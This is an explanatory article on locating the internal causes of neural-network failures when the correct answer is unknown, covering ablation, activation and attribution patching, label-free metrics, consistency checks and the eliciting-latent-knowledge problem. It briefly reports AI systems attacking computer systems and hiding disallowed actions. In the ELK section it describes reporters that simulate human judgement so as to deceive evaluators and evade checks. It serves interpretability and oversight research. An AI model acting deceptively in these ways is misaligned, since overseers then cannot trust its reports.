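# Locating the internal source of a model's failure when nobody knows the correct answer

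## What it means to diagnose a failure without a correct answer

Diagnosing a failure in a neural network means finding the internal parts that produced a wrong or unwanted output. A network learns its behaviour from training examples, not a programmer's instructions, so there is no faulty line of code to find. Researchers disable parts of the network, or calculate how strongly each part influences the output, to see what moves the output towards the correct answer. These methods normally need someone to supply that answer. Nobody can do so for open-ended tasks or tasks beyond human ability, so researchers have to measure something else instead.

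This work has recently become more urgent. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the Anthropic team that studies the insides of models now prioritises finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour, because AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions.

Some failures are easy to identify because the correct answer can be looked up. *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) tested Gemma-3-4B-it, a small open language model from Google, on 97 prompts about the capitals of American states and of countries, such as "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model got 42 of them wrong, mostly by stopping halfway and naming the state or country instead of its capital. It answered Florida for Tampa and Switzerland for Zurich, when the correct answers were Tallahassee and Bern.

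A research plan is much harder to grade. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) paid 43 researchers to carry out ideas for new ways of prompting language models, some from human experts and some from a language model. Each researcher spent an average of 103 hours. Before the experiments, reviewers rated the model's ideas 6.00 out of 10 for expected effectiveness and the human ideas 4.83. Afterwards, the scores were 4.13 and 4.78. Scores before and after were mostly only weakly correlated, so an expert's rating of an untried plan seems to be poor evidence of how the plan will turn out. It is also unclear whether a model can grade plans. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) describes a system that correctly predicted whether a new, unpublished idea would beat its baseline in 21 of 33 cases. Random guessing would do at least that well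 about one time in twelve.

Even 103 hours of work would not show whether a superhuman chess engine has rated a position correctly. One such engine, Leela Chess Zero, rates positions from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win), assuming the best play from both sides. People can score the engine by whether it wins its games, but *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) points out that they cannot check an individual rating, because no human knows what the best play would lead to.

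### The parts of a network

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs one new token at a time. The input tokens pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information from one token's position to another's, and a block of units called neurons, which process the information at each position. Gemma-3-4B-it has 34 layers. It keeps a list of 2,560 numbers for each token, and each layer uses these numbers and adds to their values.

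A component is any part of the network that a researcher can examine or alter separately, such as a layer, an attention head or a neuron. Its activations are the numbers it produces while processing an input. They change with every input, unlike the network's weights, which stay fixed after training.

At the top of the stack the network gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities: a token with logit z gets a probability proportional to e^z. Only differences between logits matter, so if "Switzerland" scores 2 higher than "Bern", the model gives it e², or about 7.4, times the probability. A researcher can therefore express the Zurich failure as one number,

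m = logit(Bern) − logit(Switzerland),

and ask which components push m down. This is the measured quantity, and nobody can write it down without knowing that the answer is Bern.

The gradient of m with respect to an activation h is the slope of m as h changes. For a small change δ, m changes by roughly the gradient times δ. This estimate can be badly wrong for large changes, so researchers also test those directly. In ablation, they replace a component's activation with zero or an average, and in activation patching, they replace it with the activation from another run. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) patched activations from runs where the model would be right into runs where it erred, and measured how much of the correct answer's logit lead this restored. This measurement also depended on the correct answer.

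Other tools read activations without changing them. A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to detect some property from the activations, usually by taking a weighted sum of them and applying a cut-off. In one setting of the same study, a probe on the final layer identified the correct answer in 74% of the trials where the model's output was wrong. In those trials, the information had reached the last layer but did not determine the output.

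Researchers disagree about which units of a network to interpret. Early work found neurons that respond to unrelated things, such as one in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. If so, researchers have to train a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to separate the activations into features, which are directions in activation space that often correspond to recognisable concepts. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used 30 million features of a related kind to study Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku, and judged that their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that most neurons are understandable as they are, and attributes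 the early confusion largely to architectural problems in the image model that the field had studied most.

Steering changes what a model does by adding a direction to its activations or removing one. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Texas" features in the question about Dallas and activated "California" features instead, and the model answered Sacramento rather than Austin. Zahedi and colleagues made a similar swap in Gemma, at the position of the city's name, and got the new state's capital in 92% of 40 pairs. "Texas" was just as easy to read from the activations at the last word of the prompt, but swapping it there gave the new capital in at most 8% of pairs. Finding information in a component therefore doesn't show that the model's answer depends on it.

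### Four situations

How much these tools can help a researcher depends on what anyone knows about the correct answer. Asking for the capital of Switzerland is the easy case because the answer is known.

Sometimes a program can check an answer that nobody knew in advance. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so no human had to read it all. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists the conditions it had to meet: the statement in the code is the Riemann hypothesis, the code compiles, the theorem it proves is that same statement, and the proof is valid. Experts had vetted the statement, and software could check the rest. For diagnosis, such a checker is nearly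 as useful as a reference book that gives the answer, because it can at least separate right outputs from wrong ones.

The chess rating has a correct value, but nobody can check it. The same is true of a forecast until its date arrives, and of a research plan until someone spends the hours needed to evaluate it.

Other tasks have no single right answer. Lindsey and colleagues had their model finish a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active, and either word would have completed the rhyme. Bail decisions are a more serious example, since people can agree on the facts of a case and still disagree about what the court should do.

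The following sections deal mainly with questions whose answers exist but that nobody can check, and with tasks that have no single right answer. They also include questions with known answers, because researchers use these to test a method. They withhold the answers while the method runs, then use them to score the result.

Scalable oversight is the problem of judging a model's outputs when the judge could not produce or directly check the answers. One proposed approach is to have two models debate in front of a judge. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two standard definitions. Amodei and colleagues (2016) define the problem in terms of making effective use of limited human oversight in training, and Bowman and colleagues (2022) define it in terms of supervising "systems that potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task".

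### The oracle problem

Software testers faced a version of this problem long before language models existed. They need a way to decide whether a program's output is correct, which they call a test oracle. Often the oracle is just the expected output, but for a complicated simulation or a compiler, nobody may know what output to expect. *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing* (Segura, Fraser and colleagues, 2016) calls this the oracle problem and illustrates it with the sine function. Suppose a program returns −0.5365 for sin(12). Few people could say whether that is right. But sin(x) = sin(π − x) for every x, so the tester can run the program again on π − 12, about −8.858, and compare the two outputs. If they differ by more than rounding error, the tester can tell that the program has a bug without knowing the correct value of either.

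Chen and colleagues introduced this technique in 1998 under the name metamorphic testing. A relation between outputs is often easier to state than the outputs themselves. For example, the shortest path from a to b in an undirected network is as long as the shortest path from b to a, whatever that length is. A mismatch proves that at least one output is wrong but doesn't show which. A match is only weak evidence that the outputs are correct, since a program that returned zero for every input would pass the sine test, as would one that returned exactly twice the true sine.

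Fluri and colleagues apply the same idea to AI models by checking their outputs against rules that the true answers must obey. When ordinary software breaks such a rule, a programmer can read the code to look for the fault. Someone testing a neural network has only weights and activations to read, so locating a failure is a separate task from detecting it.

### The guarded diamond

A different worry is that a model's answers could pass every check people can make and still be false. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), illustrates this with a thought experiment about a diamond in a vault. An AI system operates the vault's defences using a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera will show next. The system searches for action sequences whose predicted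 footage looks good to people, and carries them out.

Many of these sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. One might let a thief take the diamond while a picture of it hides the empty pedestal from the camera, so that the diamond still appears to be there in the footage. Yet to predict that footage correctly, the predictor must in some way represent the picture and the theft. This knowledge is latent because it is in the predictor's activations but not in the video.

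An obvious remedy is to add a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. Developers train the reporter on scenes simple enough for people to be sure what happened, including some clumsy attempts at tampering, and hope it will keep giving true answers in scenes that people cannot follow.

Training might produce the intended reporter, which ARC calls the direct translator. It converts what the predictor represents into human terms. For instance, if the predictor stores what is at each point in space, the direct translator looks up the diamond's location and reports whether it is inside the vault. But training might also produce a human simulator, which uses only the footage and the actions to output what a person would conclude from them. In every training scene the person's conclusion is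 correct, so the two reporters give identical answers and fit the training data equally well. They give different answers only when someone has fooled the camera. Mistakes by the human labellers would favour the human simulator, because it reproduces the mistakes and so fits the labels better.

The Alignment Research Center offered prizes for solutions to this problem, which it calls eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). *ELK prize results* reports that the center received 197 proposals, awarded 32 prizes, and gave a counterexample to each main family of proposals. One idea was to reward reporters whose answers vary more, because a human simulator gives the same answer whenever the footage is the same. But a dishonest reporter could vary its answers by using the predictor's activations as a source of random numbers to choose among stories that fit the footage.

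*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a theorem about this worry. The paper defines an honest answer as the one that is most probable according to the model's own picture of the world. Its example is a model that learns from an engineer's labels to classify computer code as correct or incorrect. Even if every label is right, two policies fit the training data equally well: predicting whether the code is correct, and predicting what the engineer would say. The policies differ on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice. According to the theorem, if the evaluator would err anywhere outside the training data, a training method that does not favor one equally capable model over another may produce one that simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator also makes mistakes during training, and those mistakes follow a pattern that a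 model can learn, every fully capable model will simulate the evaluator.

Diagnosing failures carries the same risk. A researcher who uses human approval in place of the correct answer, and traces approval back through the network, may well find the components that make answers convincing rather than the ones that make them false.

Friedl and colleagues prove that the bad outcome is possible, but do not show that it is likely. Their result covers only training methods that depend on behaviour alone, and they suggest trying feedback from a model's internals. The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers in training but compute them from different information, so someone who can inspect the activations may be able to tell them apart. This could still fail. In one counterexample from the Alignment Research Center, the human simulator's workings are so scrambled that comparing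 it with a known model of human judgement would not reveal it.

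## What gradient and ablation methods need to be told

Ablation, patching and gradients all measure changes in a quantity that someone has to choose. For the Zurich question, the person choosing it had to know the capital of Switzerland.

### Ablation and activation patching

To ablate a component, a researcher first runs the model as usual and records the measured quantity m. They then run it again on the same input, overwrite the component's activation partway through, and let the later layers compute from the altered value. The component's effect is the change in m:

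effect = m(ablated) − m(unaltered).

Zero ablation replaces a component's activation with zeros, and mean ablation replaces it with its average over a dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, slightly prefer mean ablation because there is nothing special about an activation of zero. Both methods remove all the information the component carried. When a model completes "The Colosseum is in", its activations encode that the text is in English, that it is about the Colosseum, and that it states a fact about a location. If ablating a component spoils the answer, the loss of any of this information could be the reason.

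Activation patching is more selective. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts such techniques for non-experts, describes it with two prompts and three runs:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save its activations. The model outputs "Paris".
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in" and record the output, "Rome".
3. Run it on "The Colosseum is in" again, but replace one component's activation with the one saved from the Eiffel Tower run.

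If the output moves towards "Paris", the component carries some of the information that distinguishes the two prompts. The researcher then repeats the third run for every other component of interest.

The second prompt determines what the experiment can detect. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would show where the model represents the language, while patching from "The Louvre is in" would show where it represents the landmark. A component that behaves the same way on both prompts will not show up, however important it is.

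The direction of the patch also matters. Copying an activation from a successful run into a failed one tests whether the component is enough to restore the right behaviour, while copying in the other direction tests whether the behaviour depends on it. Suppose component C works only if A and B both work. Restoring A alone in the failed run achieves nothing, because B is still broken, but breaking A alone in the successful run stops C. If C needs only one of the two, restoring A works, and breaking A has no visible effect because B compensates. Language models contain such backups. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which other components made up for about 70% of the effect of a disabled one, so the ablation showed less than a third of its importance.

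Each component requires another forward pass, which is one run of the model from input to output. For N components and one prompt, ablation takes N + 1 forward passes and activation patching takes N + 2. The total can quickly become large. In *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) scored the 32,477 connections between components in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model from OpenAI.

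### Attribution patching

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced a shortcut that uses gradients to estimate what activation patching would find. Let h be a component's activation in the run under study, and let δ be the activation from the other run minus h. Then, to first order,

m(h + δ) − m(h) ≈ δ · ∂m/∂h.

The left side is the effect that activation patching measures. The right side multiplies each number in δ by the slope of m with respect to that number and adds the results. For example, if δ is (2, 1) and the gradient is (0.5, −0.2), the estimate is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.8, so patching should raise m by about 0.8. The same formula estimates the effect of zero ablation when δ is −h.

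The shortcut takes little compute because a single backward pass from m through the network gives the gradient for every activation.

| Method | Forward passes for N components | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | N + 1 | 0 |
| Activation patching | N + 2 | 0 |
| Attribution patching | 2 | 1 |

The backward pass has to start from a single number, so a researcher must choose the metric m before computing any gradients. With ablation, they can save the altered outputs and decide later how to score them, though mean ablation also needs some earlier runs to compute the averages.

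### Three uses of the correct answer

Textbook descriptions of patching often assume that someone knows the correct answer. In *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025), for example, the clean run uses an input the model is known to get right, and the corrupted run uses a slightly altered input it gets wrong. The effect is the change in the logit difference (the correct answer's logit minus the incorrect answer's).

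Researchers use the correct answer here in three ways. They use it to recognize that a run failed and needs explaining, to set the direction of the measured quantity m so that a rise means an improvement, and to check whether a repair worked, since the repaired model should now give that answer.

Researchers need to know which answer is correct to tell whether an ablation repaired a model or broke it. Suppose a model is choosing between two tokens, A with a logit of 2.0 and B with a logit of 1.0. A researcher ablates one attention head, and the logits become 1.2 for A and 1.5 for B. The difference A − B has fallen from 1.0 to −0.3, and the model now answers B. These measurements are the same whether A is wrong and the head caused the failure, or A is right and the head supported the correct answer.

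The measurement can mislead even when the correct answer is known. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that almost any damage to a model that gives a wrong answer can look like a partial repair. The damage makes the output closer to uniform, which reduces the wrong answer's lead. They advise checking the two answers separately as well as the difference between them. In the example above, flattening the output could have reduced the difference to zero, but something more specific must have pushed it to −0.3.

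### Quantities that need no label

Gradient and ablation methods need a number to differentiate or track, and there are several ways to get one without knowing the correct answer. The simplest is to use the model's own output, such as the logit of the token it chose, or that logit minus the runner-up's.

*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) applies this idea to ordinary text. An attribution graph is a diagram of the features that led to a predicted token, with the estimated influence of each on the next. The study built graphs for 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia, had a language model rate how interesting they were, and picked out ten for people to review. In one, Google's small model Gemma-2-2B continued "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". Many of the active features concerned rivers, although the prompt does not mention water, and the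 model went on to write "Fork of the Flathead River". It appears to have been planning to name a river. This is a good explanation of why the model wrote "Fork", whether or not the actual highway follows a river.

Some methods also work without a second prompt. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes information flow routes, a method that starts at the output and works backwards, keeping the inputs to each component that most resemble the sum they contribute to. It takes one forward pass and is about 100 times faster than ACDC, which automatically removes connections and checks the effect of each removal. It also avoids the arbitrary choice of a contrasting prompt. In a standard test where a model must complete a date range with a later year, the parts that patching identifies can change substantially depending on whether the year in the contrasting prompt ends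 in "01" or "00". However, information flow routes still trace whatever answer the model predicted, even if it is wrong.

Another option is to measure how far the output moves, in any direction. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the unaltered model's probabilities P and the altered model's probabilities Q:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(v) ln(P(v)/Q(v)),

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. It is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. In the two-token example, the probability of A falls from 0.731 to 0.426 and that of B rises from 0.269 to 0.574, so the divergence is

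0.731 ln(0.731/0.426) + 0.269 ln(0.269/0.574) ≈ 0.19 nats,

a nat being the unit that goes with natural logarithms. The head clearly matters, but 0.19 does not show whether it does harm. A different head whose ablation raised A − B from 1.0 to 2.6 would also score about 0.19, even though removing it makes the model more confident in A. Ranking components by KL divergence therefore mixes those that produced the answer with those that were working against it.

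KL divergence penalises any departure from the model's original output, which is useful when the goal is to identify all the parts involved in a task. Researchers have found attention heads that consistently make a model worse at a task. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that someone could leave these heads out and end up with a subset that appears to outperform the whole model. Measuring KL divergence would reveal the omission, because leaving the heads out changes the output. However, KL divergence also picks up a lot of variation unrelated to the task.

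The difference between reproducing a model's output and getting the answer right is visible in Zheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *S^3martCirc*, who search for the set of components responsible for a task. Their method is "self-supervised", but the search minimises

α KL(P_full‖P_part) − (1 − α) ln P_part(y),

where P_full comes from the whole model, P_part comes from the model with the other components masked, and y is the correct token. The first term rewards the selected part for matching the model and the second rewards it for being correct, with α setting the balance. The second term would be unnecessary if matching the model were enough to ensure correct answers. Setting α to 1 would remove the need for labels, and with it any pressure towards the right answer.

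KL divergence can have a direction if the reference is a different run. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) defines the effect of a patch as the divergence of the corrupted run from the clean run, minus the divergence of the patched run from the clean run. A positive effect means the patch brought the output closer to the clean one. That is an improvement only because the researchers chose a clean run for which they knew the correct answer.

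Attribution patching needs the least compute of these methods, but in its basic form it cannot use KL divergence from the unaltered model, the most widely applicable quantity that requires no labels. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) explains that this divergence is zero before anything changes and can never be negative, so the unaltered model is at a minimum, where the gradient is zero. The first-order formula therefore gives an effect of zero for every component.

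Ablation avoids this problem but has another. Near the divergence's minimum, halving a small change in the logits cuts the divergence to about a quarter, so most connections in a network get extremely small scores. Yang and colleagues found that PyTorch, which most of this work uses, often calculates such small values incorrectly. At standard precision, the scores were negative or off by more than 10% for 19%, 46% and 59% of the connections in three tests on GPT-2 models. These errors hardly affected the largest scores, and the top 1,000 connections stayed the same. At half precision the errors were far more serious, and on GPT-2 medium only 38% of the connections ranked in the top 1,000 belonged there. Computing the divergence directly from the logits, instead of from rounded probabilities, removed nearly all of these errors.

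Rounding can also turn a token's probability into exactly zero, which makes the KL divergence infinite. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports this for the small model Pythia-160M. Its main results used differences in logits or probabilities instead, which was possible because its tasks had known answers. Its experiments with KL divergence pointed to the same conclusions.

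### Label-free importance

*Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) covers models that turn an input into a list of numbers with no agreed meaning, as when a network compresses images. An ordinary importance score shows how much each part of the input, such as a pixel, contributed to one chosen output. For a classifier, researchers usually choose the output for the true label or, if they don't have the label, the one with the highest predicted probability. When the outputs have no agreed meaning, there is no obvious one to choose.

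The solution is to use all the outputs at once and give each a weight equal to its own value. Let f(x) be the list of outputs for the input x, and a_i(f_j, x) the importance of input feature i for output j. The combined importance is Σ f_j(x) a_i(f_j, x), summed over j. Calculating this output by output would be slow. But most importance scores are linear, meaning that the score for a weighted sum of functions is the same weighted sum of their scores. So it is enough to calculate the importance once, for the single function

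g_x(x̃) = ⟨f(x), f(x̃)⟩ = Σ f_j(x) f_j(x̃),

where x̃ is an altered version of x. The weights f(x) stay fixed at their original values while x̃ varies. If the original scores add up to the output minus a constant, a property called completeness, then the new ones add up to the squared length of f(x) minus a constant. No part of the total goes missing.

The method was designed for input features, but the same function can score an ablated head. In the two-token example, with the probabilities as outputs, g is 0.731² + 0.269² ≈ 0.61 before the ablation and 0.731 × 0.426 + 0.269 × 0.574 ≈ 0.47 afterwards. Unlike KL divergence, g shows which way the output moved, because it falls when the output moves away from the original answer. The drop shows that the head was supporting A, but it would be the same size if A were wrong.

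All three substitutes have this problem for the same reason. Two worlds could contain the same model and prompt and differ only in whether A is the correct answer. The model's own output, the KL divergence and g are all computed from the model and the prompt, so they take the same values in both worlds, even though the head is at fault in only one. These quantities can be used to explain why the model gave this output, but not why the output is wrong. Influence functions, which trace a prediction back to training examples, have the same limitation when that prediction is the model's own.

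Using the model's own answer in place of the correct one works for studying how the model succeeds, but not for finding the source of its failures. If a model is right 90% of the time, treating its answers as correct gives m the right direction on 90% of questions and the wrong direction on the other 10%, which are the failures.

The substitutes still help narrow the search, because if the answer is later found to be wrong, the components that supported it are a sensible place to look. Giving the measurement a direction requires information from outside the single run, which the difference between paired responses could provide.

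### How the choice of quantity changes the result

Even when the correct answer is known, two reasonable measures can lead to different components. In 2023, Zhang and Nanda compared two such measures, the correct answer's probability and its logit lead over an alternative answer (the logit difference). One of their tests used GPT-2 XL and 145 pairs of factual prompts like those about the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. They patched groups of five neighbouring layers at each token of the landmark's name. An earlier study had proposed that the model retrieves the fact at the name's last token. The effects at that token were 4.33 times as large as at the middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times as large when measured by logit difference, which is much weaker support for the proposal.

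Probability has a more serious flaw: it can miss components that hurt the model. Another of Zhang and Nanda's tests used sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which should end with "Mary". Earlier research had identified two attention heads in GPT-2 small that noticeably hurt performance on this task. Zhang and Nanda patched each head's activation from a clean run into a corrupted run, where a harmful head should lower the probability of "Mary". But that probability already averaged only 0.03 in the corrupted run, so patching could lower it by at most 0.03 on average. They counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the mean, which for a harmful head meant below about −0.027. One of the two heads scored −0.022, so they missed it using probability, but they detected it using either logit difference or KL divergence.

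When they replaced all the names in the corrupted prompt with unrelated ones, the probability of the original name fell to 0.0005, and they could not detect either harmful head by that measure. They could still detect both with logit difference, which has no lower bound. The two measures differ because probability is not proportional to what a component adds. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit might raise a token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on its starting value. They recommend computing several measures and trusting logit difference most when they disagree.

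The choice of measure doesn't always matter so much. *Weight Patching* (2026), a study of how instructions control a model's output, ranked the components of Llama-3.1-8B on a task called English Capital. It ranked them once by KL divergence and once by similarity to a reference vector inside the model, and the two maps of important components were nearly identical. This agreement is some evidence of where the behaviour is located, but neither measure was meant to show whether the behaviour is correct.

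The replacement activation can also affect the outcome. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that zero ablation, mean ablation and activations from another input may yield different sets of important components for the same model and task. Zhang and Nanda found something similar when they compared two ways of corrupting a name: swapping it for another name and adding random noise to it. For factual prompts, the noise raised the peak effect in the middle layers two to five times. The noise also made a head that normally helps with the John and Mary task look harmful. They suspect that noise produces activations unlike any that occurred in training, and recommend swapping names wherever possible.

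Some newer methods learn which part of an activation to replace, and the label used for training can distort their results. Distributed alignment search trains a direction in activation space so that patching along it makes the model give a specified answer. Researchers have often taken a large effect as a sign that the direction captures the concept cleanly. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, tested this on a movie review with the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B. They patched a learned direction just before the output and measured the logit difference between "terrible" and "great". Patching the direction changed this difference three times as much as replacing the whole activation.

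Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, to first order, the effects of perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect. Training that rewards larger effects will tend to find a direction whose influence the rest of the activation normally offsets. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained the direction to match the effect of replacing the full activation, most of the excess disappeared. So a large effect may come from how the researcher used the label, and the obvious check is to patch the whole activation as well.

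### How accurate attribution patching is

Attribution patching adds its own error because it uses a straight line to estimate a large change in a curved function. Syed and colleagues compared its estimates with real activation patching in a small attention-only model that completes Python documentation. The estimates accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in the measured effects (R² = 0.27). The slope of the best-fitting line was 0.531, which they interpret to mean that the estimates were about twice as large as the true effects. For the connections with the largest errors, m curved downwards as the activation moved from one run's value to the other's, so a straight line from the starting point overshot.

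Even so, when Syed and colleagues kept the connections with the highest estimated scores, they recovered the circuits that earlier researchers had worked out by hand. Overall, their method did this at least as well as ACDC, with much less computation. They acknowledge that comparing against known circuits works only for tasks people already understand, and that the hand-made circuits are themselves imperfect.

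Missing an important component is worse than overestimating its effect, which at least keeps it on the list. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, identified two ways a component can be missed. It may sit at a point where small changes do almost nothing, although a large one would have a big effect. Its effects along different paths through the network may also nearly cancel, so that a small error in estimating any of them swamps the total. Kramár and colleagues adapted the method to deal with both problems, and proposed using it as a first filter before activation patching.

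Those results are now history, and two papers from 2026 go further. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add the next term of the approximation:

m(h + δ) − m(h) ≈ δ · ∂m/∂h + ½ δᵀHδ,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slope itself changes. Earlier corrections had looked at the curvature of the component being patched. Zhang and Wang found that this was almost uncorrelated with the curvature that matters, which comes from the rest of the network and was between 2 and 66 times as large.

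One extra backward pass gives Hδ without computing the whole of H but, unlike the original gradient, this has to be done separately for each component. To save time, they divide the size of the second term by the size of the first and correct only the components where this ratio is high. On GPT-2's version of the John and Mary task, this achieved 97% of the improvement with 28% of the computation. On Pythia-410M, a cut-off of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but nearly two thirds of the components it flagged were fine.

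For large changes, the correction can be applied in several smaller steps. The table gives the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
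| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

The results for names are mostly very good, although a single correction made them much worse on Pythia. On factual questions, where the researchers replaced a word with a random token, errors of around 50% remained even after five steps. Anyone using attribution patching on such questions would still need to check the top candidates directly.

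Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, build that verification into the method. On a given prompt, they found that most of the errors are in the same direction. So they measure a small sample of components with activation patching, take the median error, and shift all the remaining estimates by that amount. They spend the rest of the budget measuring the components with the largest estimates. With 256 exact measurements per layer on Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26%, compared with spending the same time only on the largest estimates. The remaining error was about 1% of the total effect. On a 32-billion-parameter model, the reduction was 14% to 18%.

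Errors also recur from one prompt to the next, so a correction learned on some prompts can make averages over other prompts more accurate. On factual questions, the correction cut the error in the average effects by 75% to 79%. For one model on the names task, however, it raised the error by 52%. Zhang and colleagues suspect this happened because the components they had measured were not representative, since they had chosen the ones with large estimates.

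A second-order method might get around the zero gradient of KL divergence, because the second derivatives there are not zero. But both lines of work have so far relied on known answers. Zhang and Wang measure the log-probability of the correct token, while Zhang and colleagues measure its logit lead over an alternative and leave open-ended text to future work. Their corrections bring the estimate closer to what activation patching would find for a given m, but someone still has to choose m.

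## Detecting errors through inconsistent answers

A researcher cannot tell from one answer alone whether the components behind it were doing harm. A second question can help if the true answers to both must obey some rule, as the two outputs in the sine test must.

### Rules that true answers must obey

Fluri and colleagues build each consistency check from two conditions. P is a relation between questions, and Q is a relation between answers. They choose the two so that whenever the questions x₁, …, xₙ satisfy P, the true answers satisfy Q. A model f is consistent with respect to P and Q if, for all questions,

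P(x₁, …, xₙ) ⟹ Q(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)).

For the sine function, P is x₂ = π − x₁ and Q is that the two outputs are equal. For forecasts, P could be "the first event can happen only if the second does" and Q "the first probability is no higher than the second". To satisfy Q, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage.

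If the questions satisfy P but the model's answers violate Q, at least one answer must be wrong, because the true answers satisfy Q. For forecasts, the "true answer" has to mean the probability that sound reasoning from the evidence would give, because the event will either happen or not.

A check is sound if every violation is a real error, and complete if it catches every error. Fluri and colleagues mostly use strict rules, which favour soundness over completeness. For example, a model that gives Argentina a 90% chance of winning and a 95% chance of surviving the group stage passes the check that winning can't be more likely than surviving, however weak the team is. Looser rules would catch more errors but also raise false alarms. Even the rule that rewording a question shouldn't change the answer is a little loose, because the new wording may describe a slightly different event. Someone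 would have to judge whether each violation is a real error.

A set of rules misses fewer faults when the rules are more varied. Segura and colleagues describe an experiment in which students wrote rules for five programs that implement algorithms. Three to six varied rules found faults about as well as comparing the programs' output with the expected output. That is encouraging for small programs, but a language model answers questions on so many subjects that a few rules could hardly cover them.

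### Checking a superhuman chess engine

Chess has strict rules that an amateur can verify. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, which rates positions from −1 to 1, with a search of 400 nodes per position. They made four kinds of change that should not affect the rating and recorded how often it moved by more than a given amount.

| Change | Positions | Over 0.05 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 | Over 0.75 |
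|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect the board | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% |
| Play the engine's recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% | <0.01% |
| Swap the two players' positions | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | <0.01% | 0% |

Rotating a chess position leaves its correct evaluation unchanged only if the board has no pawns, which move in one direction, and neither player can castle. Such positions are rare in master games, so the researchers generated them at random. They also compared the engine's evaluations across several rotations and reflections of each position and kept the largest difference, which gave the engine more chances to fail than the other tests did.

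Playing the recommended move is not quite a strict test, because uncertainty shrinks as a game goes on. A good engine's rating should therefore drift by roughly 1/N when N single moves remain. Some of the differences just over 0.05 may be harmless, and Fluri and colleagues do not count drift of this size as a failure.

Large differences are rare but serious. In about 180 of the 200,000 positions (0.09%), just turning the board round changed the rating by more than a quarter of the whole scale. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. The estimate dropped to 0% once Black had made the move, a blunder that gave White a chance to deliver checkmate.

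More search reduced failures, but less than proportionally. Increasing the search eightfold, to 3,200 nodes, divided the number of failures by 3 to 6.6, depending on the size of the discrepancy. The relationship was close to a straight line on a logarithmic plot, with each doubling of the search dividing the failures by about 1.4 to 1.9.

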